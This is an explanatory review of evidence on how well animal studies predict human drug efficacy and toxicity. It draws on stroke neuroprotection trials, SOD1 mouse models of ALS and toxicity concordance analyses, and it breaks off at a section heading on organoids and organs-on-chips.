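Ineichen and colleagues report 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in people, but this figure is harder to interpret. It compares how often studies were positive, so it doesn't mean that 86 of every 100 treatments that worked in animals also worked in patients. The team took 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. For each treatment, they compared the share of clinical studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were positive, and the pooled ratio was 0.86. Overall, 79% of 1,496 animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of 515 clinical studies and 50% of 220 randomised trials.

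A ratio like this can be high even when animal studies point to the wrong treatment. Suppose that 90% of animal studies and 45% of human studies favour treatment A, while 60% of animal studies and 90% of human studies favour treatment B. Anyone relying on the animal studies would choose A, although B does better in humans. The ratios of human to animal results are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, and their average is 0.87 on a logarithmic scale, which such analyses normally use.

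The results for separate groups of diseases show how little the two measures have to do with each other.

| Disease group | Share approved | Ratio of positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 1% of 166 treatments | 0.88 (12 treatments) |
| Mental health | 0% of 16 | 0.60 (7) |
| Muscles and bones | 15% of 13 | 0.67 (6) |
| Cancer | 20% of 15 | 0.66 (3) |

The group with by far the most treatments had the highest ratio and almost no approvals. Cancer had the highest approval rate and one of the lower ratios, but that ratio could easily be due to chance because there were only three cancer treatments.

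Both figures can be true because they describe different treatments at different stages. The 86% covers treatments that had attracted a lot of animal research. Many of the human studies were small, early and uncontrolled, and the team relied on each study's own conclusion about whether its result was positive. Approval usually requires large randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that animal studies and early trials often share the same weaknesses, such as a lack of randomisation and blinding. If so, their results would agree partly because they were biased in the same direction.

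Counting positive results also doesn't show how much smaller a benefit can be in people. In one review that the team included, a cancer-killing virus shrank 80–100% of tumours in animals but 0–24% in patients.

Measuring predictive validity requires knowing whether the treatments that did better in animals also did better in patients, and neither figure shows this. The approval rate depends on how many good treatments researchers started with, and it includes treatments that did badly in animals. *The 5% Problem*, a survey of papers that cite Ineichen and colleagues, wrongly describes the 5% as a share of the treatments that succeed in animal studies. For 49 treatments (31% of those with human studies), the first animal study came out after the first clinical trial, so there was no prediction to assess.

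### Published rates from 0 to 100%

In *Animal to human translation*, Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019) collected 121 papers that compared animal and human results numerically. The success rates in these papers ranged from 0% to 100%, with no clear pattern by species or area of research.

Some of this spread comes from combining very different measurements. Of the 121 papers, 77 dealt with pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug), 28 with safety, and only 16 with efficacy or with translation in general. To compare them, the team converted correlations, predictive values and overlaps between confidence intervals into percentages. Even within a single dataset, the percentage depends on the measure used. One early comparison of drug side effects in rats, dogs and people has a sensitivity of 76%, specificity of 72% and positive predictive value of 68%. Some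 papers also compared as few as five items, so a few rates near 0% or 100% would be expected by chance.

But some of the differences are probably real. For the same five pancreatitis treatments, 81% of animal studies were positive, compared with 7.7% of human studies. For eight drugs against alcohol abuse, 92% of animal studies (45 of 49) and 74% of human studies (56 of 76) were positive. Dividing the human share by the animal share, as Ineichen and colleagues did, gives about 0.1 for pancreatitis and 0.8 for alcohol abuse.

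Leenaars and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to predict whether a given animal study will translate to humans, but consider their evidence inconclusive. In 81 of the 121 papers they reviewed, the funders or authors came from drug companies, regulators or animal rights groups, and so had an obvious stake in the answer.

### What animal safety tests catch

The most quoted figure on safety is that in 71% of cases where a drug was toxic to people, it had also affected the same organ in at least one animal species. It comes from *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000). Twelve drug companies reported 221 toxic effects that 150 drugs had caused in people during development, and company toxicologists compared them with the animal results. Each effect was serious enough to end the project, limit the dose, require monitoring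 or restrict who could take the drug. Agreement was 63% for non-rodents, mainly dogs, and 43% for rodents, mainly rats. It was highest for effects on the blood, gut and heart, and lowest for effects on the skin.

The 71% is a sensitivity, the share of toxic effects in people that also appeared in animals. Olson and colleagues collected only cases in which a drug had harmed people, so their data contain no false alarms and cannot show how often a toxic effect in animals is followed by one in people. High sensitivity alone does not show that a test can tell toxic drugs from safe ones, because a test that was positive for every drug would have a sensitivity of 100%.

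False positives can be very common in animal tests. Leenaars and colleagues describe an analysis of 287 drugs that companies had tested for cancer risk in rodents. The tests were positive for 73% of the drugs whose labels indicated a cancer risk in people, but only 20% of the 161 positive results were correct. About 15% of all the drugs carried a human cancer risk, so a positive rodent test raised the probability of that risk only from 15% to 20%.

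*Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials* (Monticello, Jones and colleagues, 2017) used an industry database with the data that Olson's survey lacked. It covered 182 molecules with both animal and Phase I results, including cases where one or both were clean, meaning they showed no toxicity. Sensitivity was 48%, specificity 84% and positive predictive value 43%. The negative predictive value was 86%, meaning that 86% of clean animal results were followed by clean human results. The paper concluded that an absence of toxicity in animals "strongly predicts a similar outcome in the clinic".

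In *Predicting Human Drug Toxicity and Safety via Animal Tests*, Bailey, Thew and Balls (2015) used public data on about 3,000 drugs and concluded that a lack of toxicity in animals provides essentially no evidence that a drug will be safe in people. They worked for groups that oppose animal testing.

### What a clean result proves

The two sides used different statistics. Predictive values depend on how common toxicity is among the drugs tested, so Bailey and colleagues preferred likelihood ratios, which measure how far a test result should change one's mind:

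positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

inverse negative likelihood ratio = specificity / (1 − sensitivity).

Multiplying the prior odds of toxicity by the first ratio gives the odds after a toxic result in animals, and multiplying the prior odds of safety by the second gives the odds after a clean result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and analysts usually call a ratio above 10 strong.

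The industry's own figures give a positive likelihood ratio of 3.0 and an inverse negative likelihood ratio of about 1.6. They also imply that roughly 20% of the comparisons involved a toxic effect in people, so the chance of a clean human result was already about 80% before any animal test. A clean animal result raised it to about 86%. That figure is high mainly because most drugs don't harm most organs in a Phase I trial. But the clean animal result still lowered the risk of a toxic effect from about 20% to 14%, which is a modest benefit and more than "essentially no" evidence.

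A much larger analysis by Liu and Fan of Johnson & Johnson, *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (2026), comes closer to Bailey's position on clean animal results. It combined two databases covering 7,565 drugs. The inverse negative ratio was below 3 for most side effects and mostly close to 1 for broad groups of side effects.

Toxic findings in animals were more informative, but their value varied a lot. Among conventional small-molecule drugs, the positive ratio was 16.1 for neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) and 10.1 for anaemia. For the vague label "hepatotoxicity" (liver damage), it was only 2.2 across all drugs. Animal findings also predicted fatigue poorly, which is unsurprising because animals can't report feeling tired.

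Clean animal results appear to be weak evidence of human safety partly because of how researchers count matches. The inverse negative ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − sensitivity), so a test that detects half of all human toxicities can score at most 2, even with no false positives. Liu and Fan looked for the same specific side effect in both species, out of nearly 14,000 terms. In Olson's survey, damage to the same organ was enough, which is a much easier match. Databases also rarely record that a side effect was absent, so Liu and Fan had to estimate their true negatives.

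Selection also biases these counts, as it does for efficacy. Companies drop many drugs that look dangerous in animals, so the tests' most useful warnings never enter the data, a bias Bailey and colleagues acknowledge. The counts also ignore dose. Developers use animal results to choose a low starting dose for the first human trial, and a test can be useful for that even if it misses half of the side effects that appear later.

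### Fialuridine and TGN1412

Animal tests can fail to reveal toxicity that is fatal in people. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, an antiviral drug, to 15 people with hepatitis B. After some weeks of treatment, seven developed liver failure. Five died, and the other two survived after liver transplants. Tests in several animal species had not revealed the danger. Shorter trials in people had not revealed it either, because the damage took so long to appear.

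Later research traced the damage from fialuridine to mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Human mitochondria have a transporter protein that lets the drug in, and mouse mitochondria lack it. Fialuridine has since become a common test case for human liver models, including liver chips.

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated immune cells through CD28, a protein on their surface. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* recounts that healthy volunteers first received it in March 2006, and that the first dose caused cytokine release syndrome, in which the immune system floods the body with signalling molecules. All six men given the drug suffered organ failure but survived. Monkeys had tolerated a dose about 500 times higher. Researchers later found that the type of immune cell that probably caused the reaction lacks CD28 in monkeys,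 so the drug had little to act on in them. The European Medicines Agency responded with a guideline on reducing risk in first human trials.

In both cases, the harm depended on a specific part of human biology that the animals lacked. Ineichen and colleagues similarly note that the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab worked in animals and in patients, but animal studies missed a severe side effect because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents. Once researchers know what is missing, they can sometimes add it. Liu and Fan report that mice with partly human immune systems can now reproduce cytokine release syndrome. These mice can help researchers test later drugs of the same kind, but nobody knew in 2006 what the monkeys lacked, so this approach could not have protected the volunteers.

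These disasters don't show how often animal tests fail. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which animal tests had detected only 19% of the serious side effects reported after drugs went on sale. That is a harsh standard, since trials in patients had presumably missed many of the same effects.

### One dataset, two verdicts on mice

Researchers have also assessed mouse models by comparing mouse and human biology directly. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) measured gene activity in the white blood cells of 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns and four volunteers given a small dose of bacterial toxin. They compared the results with mouse models of the same three conditions. By then, nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block inflammation in critically ill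 patients had all failed.

The team selected 4,918 genes whose activity changed in the human conditions and that had a counterpart in mice. In people, the changes after injuries closely matched those after burns, with an *R*² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91. Between mice and people, *R*² never exceeded 0.09. The mouse genes changed in the same direction as the human ones 47–63% of the time, where 50% would be expected by chance.

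Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the genes that had changed significantly in both species. They found correlations of 0.43 to 0.68, with 77–93% of genes changing in the same direction. *Pick one* (2014), a blog post about the dispute, quotes them blaming the earlier result on "inappropriately biased methodologies".

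A small part of the disagreement comes from reporting different statistics, since a correlation of 0.43 is an *R*² of 0.18. The rest comes mostly from the choice of genes. For example, 100 genes might respond in patients, and 30 of them might also respond in mice, nearly all in the same direction. The match looks poor under Seok's method, which includes the 70 genes that don't respond in mice, and excellent under Takao and Miyakawa's, which excludes them.

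Seok's choice is more relevant for predicting human results. A researcher who has only mouse data can't know which genes also respond in patients, so she can't apply Takao and Miyakawa's filter. She could start from the genes that respond in mice, but when Seok and colleagues tried that, correlations involving the mouse data rose only slightly, to an *R*² of at most 0.22.

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, tested whether whole pathways, groups of genes that work together in inflammation, responded alike in eight human and nine mouse datasets, rather than comparing individually chosen genes. The average predictive value was 61% between human datasets and 48% between mouse and human datasets, which was still better than chance. Mouse models in which researchers injected *Staphylococcus* bacteria or punctured the bowel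 reached 62%, about the same as between human datasets. Models in which they gave bacterial toxin by mouth or put a different bacterium into the windpipe showed no correlation.

Weidner and colleagues chose the best models after seeing the results, so the 62% is probably too high. Still, their analysis suggests that mouse models differ too much to be judged as a group. None of the three teams tested whether a drug that helped the mice would help patients, or measured how well similar gene activity predicts this.

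### The defence of animal models

The rat without ovaries is perhaps the best evidence that an animal model can predict human results well. Removing the ovaries deprives the rat of most of its oestrogen, and a drop in oestrogen also speeds up bone loss in women after menopause. In both species, cells that break down bone then outpace cells that build it. Researchers can measure bone density in both, and several kinds of drug that protect bone in women also protect it in the rat.

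Even the osteoporosis model is useful only for testing certain kinds of treatment. A treatment that prevented fractures by stopping elderly people from falling would appear ineffective in it.

Defenders also point out that drugs fail for reasons that animal tests were never meant to detect, such as a company running out of money or a rival reaching the market first. In a published exchange in 2026, Groenen argued that the high failure rate of drugs in trials doesn't show that animal models are the root cause, and blamed many failures on poor choices of biological target, dose, patients and endpoint. Filipova and colleagues replied that they had never called animal models the root cause, and that their study had not measured how well animal results predict human ones. They attributed about 23.5% of failures to non-biological reasons, but argued that Groenen had not shown that bad decisions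 explain most of the rest.

The evidence both sides discuss does not show how much of the failure rate is due to animals. AstraZeneca raised its success rate from 4% to 19% after overhauling how it chose targets, doses and patients. This supports Groenen, but the company also brought in more human-based laboratory models, including organoids. Across the industry, the share of failures due to pharmacokinetics fell from about 40% in 1991 to less than 10% in 2000. Developers evidently got better at predicting how drugs move through the body, but most drugs still failed, for other reasons.

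It is also unclear whether treatments developed without animal testing would succeed more often. Ineichen and colleagues suggest a comparison with medical devices, which companies develop largely without it and which may have similarly low success rates.

Some failures that look like differences between species may come from how researchers ran the experiments. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals got the drug about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, while patients got it after about 19.4 minutes. A drug that has to act within ten minutes would save the animals but not the patients, even if their hearts responded to it in the same way.

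## Why drugs that worked in animals failed in stroke and ALS

The cardiac arrest results may have been true of the animals but useless for patients, who got the drug later. A study like that has internal validity, because its result is true of the subjects it studied, but it lacks external validity, because the result doesn't hold for patients. Other animal studies lack internal validity, because bias or chance made a drug look helpful when it did nothing even for the animals.

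Researchers can improve internal validity by running a more careful experiment on the same kind of animal, but to improve external validity they need different animals, different timing or a different proxy. Stroke and ALS give some idea of how much each problem contributes, because in both diseases many drugs worked in rodents but failed in patients, and researchers then went back to check the rodent results.

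### Blocking an artery in the brain

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. Cells in the middle of the affected area die quickly, but the tissue around them gets enough blood to survive for a while, though not enough to work. Doctors can save some of this tissue by reopening the artery, either by dissolving the clot with a drug such as alteplase or by pulling it out through a thin tube (thrombectomy). Neuroprotection is the attempt to keep the tissue alive by other means, such as blocking the chemical reactions that kill cells deprived of blood.

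To test a neuroprotective drug, researchers usually thread a filament through an artery of an anaesthetised rat or mouse until it blocks the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of one side of the brain. They leave the filament in place or withdraw it after a set time. A day or more later, they measure the volume of dead tissue, called the infarct, and compare treated with untreated animals. *The IMPROVE Guidelines* for such experiments defend the approach on the grounds that most of the damage seems to develop the same way in rodents and people.

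O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006), in *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, counted the treatments researchers had tried. Researchers had tested 912 of them only in animals, 97 in both animals and people, and 17 only in people, so 1,026 is not the number that failed in patients. In experiments that blocked a single artery, 62% of the results were positive.

Treatments that reached patients had reduced infarcts in animals by 31% on average, compared with 24% for treatments tested only in animals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 114 treatments given to patients, 51% were first reported in people before they were first reported in this kind of animal model. So developers often weren't using the animal results to choose treatments, and some of the failures in patients are weak evidence about how well animal results predict human ones.

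*Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* lists 46 Phase III trials of 34 treatments up to 2012. The treatment made no significant difference in 43 of them, and the control group did better in two. The only positive trial was SAINT I, which tested the drug NXY-059.

### NXY-059

NXY-059 traps free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells. When O'Collins and colleagues scored treatments on how broadly researchers had tested them, it met all ten of their criteria. In tests on rats, mice, rabbits and marmosets, the drug reduced infarcts by about 43%. SAINT I then found a small but significant benefit in patients. SAINT II, a larger trial meant to confirm it, enrolled 3,306 patients within six hours of a stroke and found no improvement in disability or neurological symptoms.

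After SAINT II, Macleod and colleagues (2008) reviewed the animal data in *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*. Nine publications reported infarct volumes from 29 experiments on 408 animals, but only three mentioned randomisation. The drug's apparent benefit depended heavily on how researchers had conducted the experiments.

| Feature of the study | Infarct reduction with it | Infarct reduction without it |
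|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to drug or control | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Treatment concealed from the researchers | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Animals with high blood pressure | 17.6% | 47.8% |

Randomisation and concealment affect internal validity. A researcher who picks which rats get the drug may pick the livelier ones, and a surgeon who knows which rat will get it may operate a little more gently, without intending to cheat. In a survey that Macleod and colleagues cite, a few researchers mistakenly said they had randomised because they took animals "at random from the cage".

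High blood pressure affects external validity. Only 7% of the animals had it, compared with 77% of the patients in SAINT II. The three rows draw on overlapping studies from just nine publications, so nobody can work out how much each feature contributed. Macleod and colleagues also mention a broader analysis across stroke treatments, which confirmed that concealment and the use of diseased animals matter but gave less clear results for randomisation.

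Animals also got NXY-059 sooner than patients did, at a median of 145 minutes after the stroke began, compared with an average of 228 minutes in SAINT II. In rabbits, the drug improved behaviour when researchers gave it early but not when they waited three or six hours. This was a fairly direct warning that the drug might not help patients treated as late as those in SAINT II, but averaging the results of all the experiments obscured it.

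Even the randomised studies found a 20% reduction in infarct volume. Better methods would have made NXY-059 look much less impressive, but a drug with a 20% effect in several species would probably still have gone into trials.

### The experiments nobody published

Reviews can only combine the results they can find. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments, involving almost 20,000 animals. Only 2% of the publications reported no significant effect on infarct volume.

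To estimate what was missing, the team compared precise experiments with imprecise ones. If researchers published everything, the results of imprecise experiments would scatter widely but evenly around the true effect. In the stroke data, many imprecise experiments showed large benefits, but few showed no benefit or harm. A statistical method called trim-and-fill adds the missing counterparts and recalculates the average. It added 214 experiments and reduced the average benefit from 31.3% to 23.8%. For oestrogens, the benefit fell from 26.7% to 11.9%.

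Trim-and-fill is a rough method, because lopsided data can have causes other than missing experiments. It detected none missing for NXY-059, but a later review found four unpublished experiments with that drug, two of which showed no effect. With so few studies of one drug, the method can easily miss unpublished ones.

The average stroke experiment is also so small that it would detect a real benefit only about 17% of the time (a power of 17%). Suppose that researchers test 300 treatments, 100 of which work in rodents, and that 5% of the useless ones test positive by chance. They would get 17 true positives and 10 false ones. If bias also turned 30% of the results that would otherwise have been negative into positives, they would get about 42 true positives and 67 false ones. Fewer than 40% of their positive results would then be correct, even for rodents.

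### Running animal studies like clinical trials

A group of academic and industry researchers had tried to raise standards well before SAINT II. In their 1999 recommendations, known as the STAIR criteria, they asked developers to test several doses and treatment times, measure behaviour as well as infarcts, and repeat results in different laboratories and species. A 2009 update put more weight on randomisation, blinding and sample size, and on testing in female, old and sick animals.

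NXY-059 had met the original criteria, but only if its studies were combined. One study might have used marmosets and another might have randomised its animals. Macleod and colleagues argue that the range of evidence can sensibly be spread over many studies, but that every study needs protection against bias. Laboratories were also slow to follow the criteria. *A combined pre-clinical meta-analysis and randomized confirmatory trial approach* found that 15% of mouse studies of the enzyme NOX2, a stroke target, mentioned randomisation and 31% mentioned blinding.

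The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested six treatments on 2,615 rodents in six laboratories. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network took decisions about assigning treatments and scoring results away from individual laboratories. A coordinating centre assigned the animals at random and shipped the drugs in identical vials, and reviewers scored videos of the animals without knowing which treatment each had received. The network used equal numbers of males and females, and included old mice, obese mice with high blood sugar and rats with high blood pressure.

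The main outcome was behaviour in the corner test a month after the stroke. A rodent walks into a corner and has to turn around, and one with damage on one side of the brain tends to keep turning the same way. SPAN ran in four stages and, after each one, dropped any treatment that looked futile. All six treatments passed the first stage, which used young, healthy mice. Three were dropped after the second stage and two after the third. Animals with other illnesses were added in the second stage, so this pattern fits the idea that healthy mice are too easy a test, although the later analyses also had more data.

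Uric acid, which also neutralises free radicals, was the only candidate left. In *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities*, Patel, Kumskova and colleagues (2025) analysed 687 animals. A randomly chosen treated animal had a 56% chance of doing better on the corner test than a randomly chosen control, where 50% would mean no effect. Treated animals were also more likely to survive, and the benefit held across ages, sexes and illnesses. Brain scans showed no difference between the groups.

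If scores were normally distributed, this small effect would be about a fifth of a standard deviation, and an experiment would need roughly 340 animals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The average NXY-059 experiment had 14 animals in total. The older studies were therefore mostly measuring something other than true benefits of this size, unless their drugs were far better than SPAN's, which seems unlikely given how those drugs did in patients.

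The team first recommended more animal studies because uric acid had shown no benefit on the secondary outcomes, according to Medical Xpress' *Research team describes new preclinical system to better turn lab discoveries* (2023). In the 2025 paper, which reported the survival result, it recommended human trials. Uric acid had already been tested in one, URICO-ICTUS, in which patients received it along with alteplase. The trial found no significant benefit overall, though a subgroup of 45 patients who had a thrombectomy did better. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes plans for a US trial in patients having a thrombectomy, which resembles the withdrawal of the filament in SPAN's rodents.

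It is too early to say whether SPAN predicts human results better than ordinary animal studies. It rejected remote ischaemic conditioning, for example, in which a cuff repeatedly stops blood flow to a limb to try to trigger protective responses elsewhere in the body. A Chinese trial of 1,893 patients found a benefit, with 67.4% making an excellent recovery compared with 62.0% of controls, but patients knew which treatment they were getting. A trial of 1,500 patients that used a sham cuff found no benefit, so SPAN may have been right to reject the treatment. A successor network, SPAN2, has since eliminated five more candidates, according to the American Heart Association's *#ISC26 Closing Main Event reports on SPAN2, I-ACQUIRE, LAIS, LUMOSA, CONCERN, MeVO* (2026).

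### Nerinetide and the first successes

Nerinetide interrupts a signal that kills brain cells when they are exposed to too much of the neurotransmitter glutamate. It reduced damage in rats, and in a small human trial it appeared to reduce the tiny strokes that can occur when surgeons repair an aneurysm. Its developers then tested it during thrombectomy, so that it had a good chance of reaching the threatened tissue. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes the results.

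In ESCAPE-NA1, a trial of 1,105 patients, 61.4% of those on nerinetide were living independently after 90 days, compared with 59.2% on placebo, not a significant difference. Patients who had not also received alteplase seemed to benefit. This was plausible because alteplase activates an enzyme that can break nerinetide down, and animal experiments supported this explanation. So the investigators ran another trial without alteplase. In that trial, 45% of 454 patients on the drug reached independence, compared with 46% of 396 on placebo (Hill, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Efficacy and safety of nerinetide in acute ischaemic stroke*).

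A third trial treated people in ambulances within three hours of their first symptoms and also found no overall benefit. When analysts pooled patients from all three trials who had been treated within three hours and had the artery reopened, 56% did well on nerinetide and 48% on placebo. This could be the group the animal studies represent. But the analysts picked the group after seeing the results, and the benefit in the last promising nerinetide subgroup was not confirmed.

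Other neuroprotective treatments have started to succeed. The trials below all took place in China and measured the share of patients with a good outcome after 90 days.

| Treatment | Patients | Latest start after stroke | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butylphthalide | 1,216 | 6 hours | 12.7 points |
| Edaravone dexborneol, before thrombectomy | 1,362 | 24 hours | 5.4 points |
| Loberamisal | 998 | 48 hours | 13 points |
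| Minocycline | 1,724 | 72 hours | 5.2 points |

The loberamisal result comes from the American Heart Association's *Loberamisal for Acute Ischaemic Stroke* (2026) and the others from Gao and colleagues. The trials defined a good outcome differently, so the gains are not strictly comparable. In a smaller Chinese trial of 282 patients, breathing pure oxygen for four hours around a thrombectomy also reduced disability.

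This is a real change from one positive trial in 46, but it still needs confirmation elsewhere. The edaravone dexborneol result was borderline, the butylphthalide investigators changed their main outcome soon after the trial began, and a 496-patient South Korean trial of another drug, nelonemdaz, failed. The 2026 US stroke guideline does not recommend neuroprotection as routine treatment.

The successes don't show that animal models ranked treatments well. In the data that Sena and colleagues analysed, minocycline reduced infarcts by 31%, almost exactly the average for all 16 treatments, while NXY-059 reduced them by 44%. Minocycline also helped patients who started it up to three days after a stroke, when little of the threatened tissue would normally be left to save. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may work by limiting later damage, such as inflammation. If so, infarct measurements in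 the first day or two would largely miss the process through which it helped patients.

### The SOD1 mouse

Minocycline was also tried in ALS, where it did harm. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and most patients die within a few years of their first symptoms. In most cases nobody knows the cause, but in 1993 geneticists found that some families with ALS carry mutations in the gene for an enzyme called SOD1. Researchers soon bred mice with about two dozen copies of a mutated human SOD1 gene. These mice become paralysed and die at four to five months, and researchers judge a drug by how many days it adds to their lives.

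By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that made SOD1 mice live longer, but only riluzole, which adds perhaps two or three months to patients' lives, had also worked in people. *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model of ALS* (Scott et al., 2008) describes five years of work at the ALS Therapy Development Institute, a non-profit laboratory that tested more than 70 drugs on some 18,000 of the mice. None of the drugs clearly extended survival. The institute retested eight treatments with published benefits, including minocycline, creatine, celecoxib, ceftriaxone and riluzole, at the published doses and found no survival benefit from any of them.

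Scott and colleagues used records from 5,429 mice to look for what could explain the published benefits. Female SOD1 mice live slightly longer than males. Some mice lose copies of the mutated gene, which slows their disease, and some die of unrelated causes. Littermates tend to die at similar ages. Any of these can make small treated and control groups differ even when the drug has no effect.

A useless drug can easily seem to work by chance. Suppose that the mice live 130 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and that a laboratory compares ten mice given a useless drug with ten others. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 4.5 days, so about one useless drug in 14 will seem to extend life by at least 5%. If each group consists of two litters of five, and the correlation between littermates' lifespans is 0.3, ten mice provide about as much information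 as 4.5 unrelated ones, and the figure rises to about one in six. If the laboratory instead uses 24 mice per group and puts littermates in opposite groups, the figure falls to about one in 280.

Dozens of laboratories tested drugs and published mostly the successes, so chance alone could produce many reports of benefit from drugs that do nothing. Scott and colleagues concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise.

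Some of these mistakes harmed patients. In a US trial of 412 people with ALS, those taking minocycline declined 25% faster than those on placebo. Lithium went into trials after an Italian team reported in 2008 that it extended the lives of SOD1 mice. The team also reported that all 16 patients who took lithium had survived for 15 months, while 29% of 28 untreated patients had died. In a later British trial of 214 patients, 50% of those on lithium were alive after 18 months, compared with 59% on placebo. Careful repeats in mice found no benefit either. Poor internal validity had made the small human study as misleading to doctors as the mouse study.

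Creatine, celecoxib and ceftriaxone also failed in patients, so the careful mouse experiments matched the human trials on all of these drugs. This match is weak evidence that the mouse predicts human results, because a test in which every drug fails will match every failed trial. Riluzole also failed in the mouse experiments, though it has a small benefit in people. The mouse disease may be too fast or too severe to show that benefit, or may differ from most patients' disease in whatever riluzole acts on.

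The last possibility is serious because SOD1 mutations cause only about 2% of ALS cases. In nearly all other patients, a protein called TDP-43 forms clumps in the affected nerve cells. Patients with SOD1 mutations usually don't have these clumps, and neither do the mice. A drug that acted on TDP-43 could therefore help most people with ALS but have no effect in SOD1 mice.

### Tofersen

Tofersen treats the one form of ALS that the mouse shares with patients. It is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand of genetic material that binds to the cell's instructions for making SOD1 and causes the cell to destroy them. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. Drugs of this kind extended survival by 37 days in SOD1 mice and by more than 50 days in SOD1 rats, far more than the few days chance tends to produce.

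In the main trial, VALOR, 108 people with SOD1 mutations received tofersen or placebo for 28 weeks. The primary endpoint was the change in score on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities, such as speaking and walking, among the 60 participants whose disease was expected to progress fastest. They lost 7.0 points on tofersen and 8.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The laboratory measurements looked much better. Levels of SOD1 protein in the spinal fluid fell, as intended. Neurofilament light chain, a structural protein that leaks into the blood when nerve cells are damaged, fell by 55% in patients on tofersen and rose by 12% in those on placebo. ALS patients with higher neurofilament levels tend to decline faster and die sooner. After the trial, everyone could take the drug. At 52 weeks, those who had started on tofersen had lost 6.0 points and those who had switched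 from placebo had lost 9.5, but by then patients knew they were getting the drug.

In 2023, the FDA's advisers voted 9–0 that the fall in neurofilament was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Only three of the nine thought the clinical data were convincing evidence that the drug worked. The FDA granted accelerated approval based on the fall in neurofilament. A further trial, ATLAS, is testing the drug in people who carry SOD1 mutations but don't yet have symptoms.

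The mouse studies correctly predicted that lowering SOD1 reduces the damage, but they were a poor guide to how quickly patients would benefit because the timing of treatment differed. Researchers treated the animals before paralysis set in, whereas the people in the VALOR trial had already lost many motor neurons, which no drug can bring back.

### What careful experiments would leave

Chance and poor design may explain most of the apparent benefits of early ALS drugs in mice, because those benefits disappeared when Scott and colleagues repeated the experiments in the same strain. In stroke, poor design seems to explain only part of the failure. Randomised animal studies of NXY-059 found an effect about 60% smaller than non-randomised studies did, but the remaining benefit was still sizeable, and the drug did not help patients.

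Part of the remaining gap between animal and human results comes from how researchers cause the stroke. Alteplase helps patients, yet in the data of Sena and colleagues it had the third-smallest effect of the 16 treatments, at 22.5%. It works by dissolving clots, so it can't clear an artery that researchers have blocked with a filament. O'Collins and colleagues noted that clot-dissolving drugs do better in animals whose arteries are blocked with real clots. A better model might therefore have changed alteplase's ranking, even though perfect randomisation would not have. *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke* describes an attempt to use real clots, together with thrombolysis, across several laboratories.

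Late treatment is the explanation researchers offer most often for failures in patients, but it can't alone explain why magnesium failed. Magnesium had worked in all 11 of the single-artery experiments that O'Collins and colleagues found. In FAST-MAG, a trial of 1,700 people with suspected strokes, ambulance crews typically gave it within 45 minutes of the first symptoms, which is earlier than in many animal studies. It did not reduce disability, although the test was imperfect because some of the patients did not have ischaemic strokes.

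Brain cooling has some of the best animal evidence of any stroke treatment, with infarct reductions above 40%, but it may never have had a fair test in patients. Rats cool quickly because they are small. A European trial cooled only about 31% of its patients to the target temperature before it stopped early, with 98 people enrolled. Cooling can also cause shivering and pneumonia. The rat experiments could accurately show how cooling affects a brain deprived of blood, but they don't show whether a hospital can deliver the treatment.

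Better design of animal studies would mainly prevent human trials of drugs that never worked in animals, as SPAN2 may have done with its five candidates. That would be very valuable, since SAINT II alone enrolled more than 3,000 patients. In screening terms, better design raises the specificity of animal testing, but it doesn't add good drugs to the candidates. It also doesn't make a SOD1 mouse represent the roughly 98% of ALS patients whose disease has another cause.

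## Organoids and organs-on-chips as replacements for animals

Even a perfectly run animal experiment can't reproduce human biology that the animal lacks, such as the transporter that lets fialuridine into human mitochondria. Human cells usually have that biology but lose much of it outside the body. For example, human liver cells in a flat layer can start losing their ability to process drugs within hours (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistically resolved prediction of compound hepatotoxicity using primary human liver spheroids*). Organoids and organs-on-chips are meant to keep human cells working as they would in an organ for long enough to test a drug on them.

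### Growing an organoid and building a chip

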